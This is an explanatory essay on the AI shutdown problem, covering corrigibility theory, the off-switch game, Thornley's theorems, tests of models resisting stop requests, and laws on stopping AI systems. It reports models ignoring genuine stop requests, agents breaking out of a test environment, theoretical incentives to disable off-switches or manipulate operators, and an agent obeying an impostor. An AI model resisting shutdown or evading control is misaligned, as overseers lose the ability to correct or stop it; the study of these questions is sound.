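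Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and put most of their effort into prevention. This conclusion doesn't cover local measures, such as isolating parts of a network or cutting power to data centres, which Vermeer deliberately left out. He expects them to be an important part of any response, and suggests that when authorities know which machines to target, cutting power to those machines would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

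A widely copied AI may still be possible to stop, because the most capable models need large amounts of specialised hardware, electricity and cooling. Much of that hardware is in data centres with identifiable owners and locations. Today's systems also rely on people to replace broken chips and keep power stations running. People may not need to reach every copy if the remaining ones have too little computing power to do much harm or to spread faster than they can be removed.

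How well this works depends on finding the copies. A cloud company may see only thousands of customers running programs it can't inspect, and a model in a rented account can look much like any other customer's program. Shutting down a whole data centre avoids having to tell them apart, but the 2025 outage in Northern Virginia gave some idea of the disruption that would cause. Data centres also have batteries and diesel generators that start when the grid fails, so the computers may keep running for a day or more after the outside supply is cut, unless someone goes in and switches off the backup power.

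## Systems that have a reason to avoid being switched off

A backup generator keeps a data centre running through a power cut because an engineer designed it to. A program that plans ahead might protect its own power supply without anyone intending it, because it can't do its job while it is off. It could do this without fearing anything, just by comparing its options and finding that it scores better by staying on.

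### Why most goals favour staying on

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) made the argument with a chess-playing robot. Suppose the robot chooses whatever leads to the most wins, and expects to win 60 games in the coming year if it stays on. A one-in-ten chance that its owner will switch it off for the whole year reduces its expected wins by six. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch if doing so would lose it fewer than six wins, even though it was never given the goal of surviving. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

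The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent is also likely to protect its present goals, because it will stop working towards them if somebody changes them. The thesis therefore predicts that such agents will tend to resist correction as well as shutdown. For software, Bostrom considers keeping the same goals more basic than survival, since a program may lose little by being deleted if an exact copy exists on another computer.

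The argument applies only to goals that extend into the future, so a program that has to answer one question has no further reason to stay on once it has answered. It also shows only that an agent has a reason to stay on, which other reasons may outweigh. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis and found that even agents with randomly selected desires would tend towards some types of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires. Such tendencies are not enough to predict that a particular machine will resist being switched off.

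### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite having an incentive to resist. Their criteria, listed in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), require the system to tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair broken safety devices, and stay correctable as it develops.

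*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of trouble. The threat only gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead considers making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

One way to remove a machine's reason to avoid being switched off is to compensate it for whatever it loses by stopping. Suppose its expected score from continuing is 10 points. If stopping scores nothing, the machine gains by blocking the stop button. If stopping scores 12, it gains by pressing the button itself or getting someone else to press it. It gains from neither only when stopping scores exactly 10, and because the expected score keeps changing, the compensation has to change with it.

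Even a machine that is perfectly indifferent to being switched off isn't corrigible, because it gains nothing from having a working off button. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the machine's score by a tenth of a point, the machine won't repair it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that Soares and colleagues could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

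A system may obey an order to stop while its helper programs keep running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore models the decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, and counts a system as shut down only when any agents working for it have also stopped.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a way to give a machine a positive reason to keep its off-switch working. In their game, a robot has to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

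Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the user knows whether the action is good, she will allow it only when it is, so asking her first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because she will press it only when the action would do harm.

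But people make mistakes. If she gets it wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This beats acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The match is no accident. With equal stakes either way, the robot gains by asking only if the person is wrong less often than it would be by itself. This table shows what happens as it becomes more confident:

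| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who is never wrong | Value of asking someone who is wrong one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain what to do gains nothing by asking a person first, even one with perfect judgment. The robot decides using only its own estimate, so a robot that is 99% sure but wrong will bypass the person who could have corrected it.

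Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its gain from asking is

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the chance that the person allows the action, E[*π*′] is how fast that chance rises, on average, as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what it would lose if they had nothing to do with that value, as when lightning hits the switch. The gain is small if the robot is nearly certain of the action's value or the person is a poor judge of it. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

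Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies, but it would do its job worse, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model also leaves out other ways the robot could learn what people want. A robot that could learn in another way might disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide for itself.

The game also has no penalty for waiting, though delay usually has some drawback in practice. If the person approves everything she sees, as users of AI agents nearly always do, asking earns the same 2 points as acting at once. Any penalty for waiting, however small, would then lead the robot to act without asking.

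### Learning from interruptions

A machine simpler than the robot in the game can come to avoid interruptions without representing what its switch is for, just by learning which actions score best. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard, which earns 10 points, or go round it, which earns 6. Half the time, a worker who is worried about forklifts stops it in the yard, and it earns nothing. A robot that averages its results will value crossing the yard at 5 points and start going round, so in effect it learns to avoid the worker.

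In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid this distortion. One of them, Q-learning, values each step by the best action available afterwards, whatever happened next. On trips when nobody stops it, the robot learns that continuing through the yard earns 10, so it keeps valuing the yard at 10. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed and so values the yard at 5, but a fairly simple change corrects this. The worker must not stop the robot so often that it never learns what the yard is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that, within such limits, the robot learns the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered.

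This result protects the learning process, but a machine that can plan ahead and foresee being switched off still has an incentive to avoid it. The robot also learns nothing from being stopped, even if the worker had a good reason, whereas the off-switch game depends on the robot treating a press as information.

In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the problem to several learners. If a worker often stops one robot, another that follows it may be held up and learn to keep away from it, even though nobody has stopped the second robot. The researchers found that suitable learning rules can prevent this if each robot takes the others' actions into account, but aren't enough if each treats the others as part of its surroundings. In that case, the robots can still avoid learning this behaviour if they can detect interruptions and discard what they observed during them.

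### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asked whether any sensible set of preferences would produce an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Suppose someone will press the off button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. If the agent assigns a value of 10 to running and 4 to being off, the expected value is 7 if it leaves the button alone, 9.4 if it lowers the probability, and 4.6 if it raises it. An agent that maximizes expected value will therefore lower the probability.

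That is unsurprising for an agent that adds up scores, but Thornley's first theorem covers a much wider class. As Thorstad sets it out, the theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
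- It likes a higher chance of something better.
- It doesn't care about shifting probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Such an agent will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects with one. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

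That is hard to arrange in an agent that can rank any two outcomes, even if some of them tie. A useful agent has to prefer some results to others, such as delivering 11 parcels to delivering 10. If being off ties with delivering 10, it must rank below delivering 11, so the agent will have a reason to interfere whenever it expects to deliver 11. Thornley's other theorems concern how widespread such preferences are and what an agent will sacrifice to act on them. Perez points out that telling options apart and caring about the future make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

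Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that can't rank every pair of options. Someone torn between becoming a teacher and becoming a nurse may stay torn even if the nursing job pays ten pounds more, whereas someone who valued the two jobs equally would then choose nursing. Similarly, an agent could prefer one way of spending an hour to another but have no preference between running for one hour and running for two, so it would have no reason to hasten or delay its shutdown.

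### Putting the stop above the task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model shutdown as a game in which every option includes a shutdown instruction as well as a task. They require that the machine always has a better option than blocking a shutdown the person wants or causing one she doesn't want.

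A large penalty won't keep a machine from blocking a stop command. If blocking loses it 1,000 points, the machine will still block whenever it predicts that carrying on will gain it more than 1,000. Perez reports a proof that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the stop command needs absolute priority. The machine then compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

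Giving stop commands absolute priority causes problems when the machine is uncertain, as real machines always are. If one plan has even a one-in-a-billion lower risk of disobeying a stop, the machine has to choose it, however much useful work it gives up. The design is also safe only if everything around the machine can reach a safe state when it stops. The operators at Chernobyl wrongly assumed this when they pressed their shutdown button.

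Perez describes a 2026 proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to make being switched off a machine's main goal and its assigned work a secondary one. A weak system can't get past the safeguards that keep it running, so it does its assigned work instead. A system strong enough to defeat them would switch itself off, much as a pressure valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had suggested using such a goal as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues objected that the machine would have a reason to manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by threatening them, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. Conitzer's version has another weakness, because it protects people only if developers stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down. A company whose expensive new model keeps switching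 itself off may well treat that as a fault and train the goal out of the model.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, also a philosopher, thinks the arguments behind all this work are missing premises. Many writers cite the difficulty of shutdown to show that AI could destroy humanity, but that conclusion doesn't follow just because most goals give a machine a reason to stay on. A machine may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and these may outweigh the benefits of staying on. To destroy humanity, it would also have to resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe that would ruin many goals. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show that the machine would give little weight to human welfare, or more weight to something else.

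Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem has a similar gap, because it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop could also change an AI agent's choice, because the request is evidence that carrying on will do harm, as in the off-switch game. And an agent that cares about human wishes will care whether it interferes with the button after someone has asked it to stop, so it no longer meets the last of Thornley's conditions.

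Thorstad also rejects a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) about situations that an agent never met in training, because it assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any scoring rule that works perfectly on its training. Under that assumption, for each rule that favours shutdown in the new situation, swapping two scores gives an equally likely rule that favours something else. With nine such alternatives, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one in ten. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems don't learn this haphazardly, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake, for example, is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

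These are good objections to a proof that catastrophe is inevitable, but they do less to weaken the everyday case for a reliable off-switch. A company whose agent is deleting the wrong files needs it to stop even if humanity is in no danger. The dog's obedience is reassuring only if the machine resembles the dog. An agent that treats a request as evidence about what it should do may still override it if it is confident enough that the person is mistaken.

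Thorstad's other objection is that some of the remedies make agents perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Thornley, trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they run. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to postpone their shutdown. The measure of neutrality was

−Σ *p*ₗ log₂ *p*ₗ

where *p*ₗ is the chance that a run lasts *l* steps. With two possible lengths, it is highest when each has a probability of one half. The measure of usefulness was the share of coins an agent collected, on average, out of those it could have expected to collect in a run of the same length.

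The agents scored almost perfectly on both measures. But suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always postpones its shutdown and collects 100. A neutral one postpones it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, yet still counts as fully useful. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

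Some of this loss is intended, because the design is meant to stop agents from delaying their shutdown to earn more. But running for longer is often harmless and useful. A cleaning robot that was neutral about how long it runs would have no reason to recharge its battery.

### Tests on current AI models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some language models obstructed their own shutdown to finish a task. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated this behaviour in three leading models by clarifying the instructions, which suggests that it arose from ambiguity about which instruction took priority. Perez cites a study by Chen Chen and colleagues (2026) that used realistic, harmless scenarios. The misbehaviour rate for resisting shutdown was 15.8%, among the lowest of the motives examined; the rate for saving effort was 26%. The shutdown rate isn't negligible,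 but it is far below the rates in experiments designed to provoke resistance.

Perez also argues that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows such behaviour outside the laboratory. The agents did break out of their test environment, but METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, which isn't the same as trying to stay switched on.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models by inserting stop requests into recordings of programming work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in about 2% of the 63,000 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time on each of the three sets of tasks, but no model complied every time.

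Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and still kept working, often mentioning unfinished work. When Kimi K3 received a message to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

The researchers also ran trials without the signature check. In some of these, they hid a fake stop request in a file or other data that the model had to read, so the correct response was to keep working. These are the results for one set of tasks:

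| Model | Didn't comply with a genuine stop, signature check available | Didn't comply with a genuine stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake stop, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

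When models could not check who sent a request, those that most readily obeyed their operator were generally also the easiest for an impostor to stop. Some apparent resistance may therefore be a reasonable response to a request that could come from an impostor. Perez recounts a separate case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

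The trials measured only how a model responds to a request to stop, and an operator who can revoke the model's credentials doesn't need its cooperation to stop it. They also gave the models no goals beyond the assigned task, so they can't show how a model would behave if it had picked up another goal in training. Biyani and colleagues point out the more basic gap that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their test.

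## Who may stop a system, and why organisations hold back

Even when an off-switch works, somebody has to decide to use it. People often don't, because stopping is expensive, others depend on the system, or they don't know whether the decision is theirs.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose a company runs an AI service that takes orders for shops, and an engineer sees signs of a fault. If the fault is real, it will do $500 million of damage unless the company shuts the service down for a day, which would cost the company $2 million. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *D* the damage and *C* the cost of stopping, a shutdown is worth it on average when

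*p* > *C*/*D*

which here means a chance above 0.4%. But the answer depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts:

| Whose losses count | Cost of stopping | Damage avoided | Stop if the chance of a real fault is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's, if it would pay for all the damage | $2 million | $500 million | 0.4% |
| The company's, if it would pay for a fifth of the damage | $2 million | $100 million | 2% |
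| The same, if it would also lose $8 million of business to a rival | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Everyone's, if the shops would lose $8 million during the shutdown | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |

A company in the third row waits until the chance reaches 10%, five times the level at which stopping would be best for everyone. It waits this long because it ignores most of the damage to other people and counts the business it would lose to a rival, which isn't a loss overall because the rival gains it. Some hesitation is reasonable, because the shops lose money when the service stops. That loss raises the threshold in the last row from 0.4% to 2%.

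Even a correct decision to stop a system will usually look like a mistake afterwards. If the chance of a real fault is 2%, stopping will turn out to have been unnecessary 49 times out of 50. Everyone will see the lost orders, but not the disaster that might have happened. An engineer who expects blame for each false alarm will want much stronger evidence before speaking up.

Companies could avoid the problem of rivals by all stopping together, but each does better if it continues while the others stop. Perez notes that Anthropic's policy on dangerous models covers three situations that depend on what competitors are doing, and commits the company to delay development as needed in only two. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace across the industry, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations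 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the idea, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

### Whose decision it is

In August 2012 a pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Workers spent more than two hours trying to find and repair the leak while the unit kept running. Chevron already let any employee stop unsafe work, but nobody shut down the unit before the pipe broke and the escaping vapour caught fire.

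Perez reports that California afterwards required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. This division makes sense because an employee who notices a leak may not know how to shut down a refinery safely, but it also means that the employee has to persuade the operator.

Public officials' powers to stop a plant vary widely. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do so. The American environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court would be impractical. European law requires governments to close a chemical plant if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

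If nobody has clear authority, whoever was nearest the controls tends to get the blame. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility for a machine they had little control over.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how their owners allocate authority. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part reaches the others before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is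 both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the valve the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Other instruments appeared to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. The reactor needed that cooling, and about half of the core melted.

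Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system is built, not because they are frequent. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can investigate something odd and improvise. Tight coupling leaves no time for that, so everyone has to carry out responses that managers fixed in advance. Perrow thought an organisation could not do both, and recommended giving up nuclear power.

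Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. From the 1980s they studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. They found that a carrier's crew could switch between the two ways of working. Rank mattered most in quiet periods, but during landings authority moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor who saw a danger could halt operations.

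Such an organisation also has to reward people for stopping it. Writers on high reliability often describe a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His superiors diverted every aircraft in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day they held a ceremony to commend him.

Carriers have advantages that most organisations lack. Their crews practise constantly, money is rarely the main concern, and aircraft can often circle or land elsewhere. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses in what had looked like an excellent record, and he thought they supported Perrow.

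Both theories are hard to test. Perrow didn't predict how often normal accidents would happen, so a long safe period doesn't refute him, and by his own account most accidents have simpler causes. The Berkeley group chose organisations that had already done well, so it is hard to tell what these did differently from less successful ones. Still, the group showed that people can organise themselves to stop dangerous work much more readily than Perrow expected, at least where they practise often. Perez considers AI agents complex and tightly coupled, and argues that the law should treat their failures as normal.

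### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British Royal Commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

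In the shop example, *C* is small at first, but nobody can estimate *p* or *D*. By the time there is good evidence about both, *C* has grown because the shops have dismissed the staff who used to take orders by phone.

The dilemma is only a tendency. People foresee some harms early, and governments did remove lead from petrol, although it took decades. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that would be easy to correct if they turned out badly, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem.

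### The 737 MAX and the drilling moratorium

Two American cases show how important it is for the evidence to cover everything that an authority wants to halt. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March and the European regulator did so on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March, the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. The law lets the FAA issue emergency orders without going to court, and it grounded the model before anyone had established the cause of the crash.

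The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after 20 months, once it had decided what had to change. Every aircraft needed the corrections, including new software, before flying again, and pilots needed new training. Perez points out that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone, not on the accident investigators finishing their work.

The drilling case began in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous spill. The Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. In June a judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". He objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

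The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge treated this as contempt of court, but an appeals court later disagreed because he had blocked only the original order, not the department's power to issue a new one. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. One legal article that Perez cites puts the losses at about 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs and reports that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. The spill and the stricter rules that followed would probably have caused part of both declines even without a moratorium.

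The two crashes were good evidence about the whole 737 MAX fleet because every plane had the same flight-control software. One explosion was weaker evidence about other rigs, since their equipment and crews differed. But the department reasonably answered that it couldn't yet tell the safe rigs from the dangerous ones, and that the ships and crews needed to respond to a second spill were busy with the first.

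Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, as with the 737 MAX. But a flaw may matter in one use and not in another, so stopping every use can still go further than necessary.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the US government wanted to stop an AI model in June 2026, it had no equivalent of the FAA's power to ground aircraft. Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

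On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both versions. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, which it did for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

The government argued that someone had demonstrated a way round the safeguards. If the method worked widely, members of the public could have used abilities that Anthropic had meant only for vetted defenders. The government did not publish the order or any specific finding about national security.

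Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The absence of known harm three days after a release is a weak argument against a stop, because a stop is meant to prevent harm. The claim about other models is stronger, because withdrawing one model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But outsiders can't judge either side's case well without the government's evidence. The legal tool was also poorly suited to the danger, because the order covered only foreigners, and an American who got round the safeguards would have been just as dangerous.

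Anthropic then trained a classifier, an automatic filter, that blocked the method, and restored access in stages. This resembled the staged return of the 737 MAX, except that no existing rules set out what Anthropic had to prove. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the view of the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it. The same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest after a government request that was backed only by voluntary agreements.

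### How often people stop harmful AI

Such interventions are unusual. Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out what had stopped each system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents separately by fixed rules. He settled their disagreements by a procedure he had set in advance, and decided the hard cases himself. After he removed 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part, 1,213 remained:

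| What stopped the system | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off in the system itself | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

In about 80% of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but this does not count as a stop because the harm was already over.

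In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, somebody could have used an existing off-switch or other means of stopping it. In the other 632, stopping the system was possible in principle. In 506 of these, people had the technical means, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make someone else use them. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

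The gap varied with the type of harm. Perez classified it as legal in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of cases of harm to society and 83% of cases of harm from false or damaging information, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. It was legal in 14% of cases involving agents that acted with little supervision. New legal powers would therefore do little to prevent harm from many of the driverless cars and robots in the collection, because nobody yet had a way to stop them in time.

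These figures call for some caution. The database contains only reported incidents, so a stop that prevented any harm would rarely appear in it. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but because the answer was so often "nothing", two coders choosing at random in the same proportions would agree about 65% of the time. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of cases. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed the coding of five.

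The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain still, because Perez has no figure for how often the two models agreed on it. The split also depends on his rule of classing deepfakes and similar material as legal gaps, even though nobody can reliably screen out such material in advance. Moving just the 236 legal gaps among the information cases to the technical side would cut the overall legal share from 80% to 43%. The groups with mostly technical gaps are small, with 64 incidents of physical harm and 35 involving agents. Of the 51 technical gaps in the physical group, 18 involve chatbots, such as ones that gave harmful medical advice, rather than machines that move.

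### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding duty or power to stop something:

| Law | What it provides |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must have a stop function, and organisations must suspend their use of a system that may be dangerous |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | After a serious incident, companies must correct, suspend or recall a system, and authorities can require suspension or recall |
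| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies must stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |
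| China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI | Companies must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and regulators can order it to stop if the company won't correct it |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A company must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the first three target a running system. None of the forty covers an agent's servers, chips or power supply. Twelve American states have passed laws that require operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none of these laws requires the operator to end the conversation.

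The European stop duty is in Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act. A hospital might use a high-risk AI system to decide which patients doctors see first. Once the duty applies, the system's maker must build in a way for staff to stop it, and the hospital must assign somebody to supervise it. If the hospital has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, a separate article requires it to suspend its own use and tell the maker and the authorities. Other hospitals can keep using the system.

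No public authority may press that stop button. National regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the Act gives the company up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten if someone has died and two for the most widespread cases. The European Commission can also require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

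The Act can also separate the duty to stop a system from the ability to do so. If another company sells the hospital's system under its own name, that company takes over the maker's legal duties. The original maker then has to provide only information and reasonable technical help, even if it still runs the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

American law imposes no similar duty. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create one. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

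The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off some or all users, and shut it down completely. The Homeland Security Secretary could order such measures after deciding that one of these incidents had happened outside structured testing:

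- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hid an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown tools;
- there was a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

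The government would order the company to act rather than control the system directly, according to Anadolu Agency. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by having the company slow the system down. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would then check.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force during that time. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the law's general duties and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would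 take in more each day than it paid in fines.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that one of the models involved was unreleased. A judge might decide that structured testing ended when the agents left the test environment, but the bill doesn't settle this. The bill also requires the Secretary to wait until an incident has happened, whereas a rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

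In late November 2026 the Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, after which it would need to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers for the next Congress, and Lieu will be one of their leaders in the House. But a Republican president can still veto bills, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

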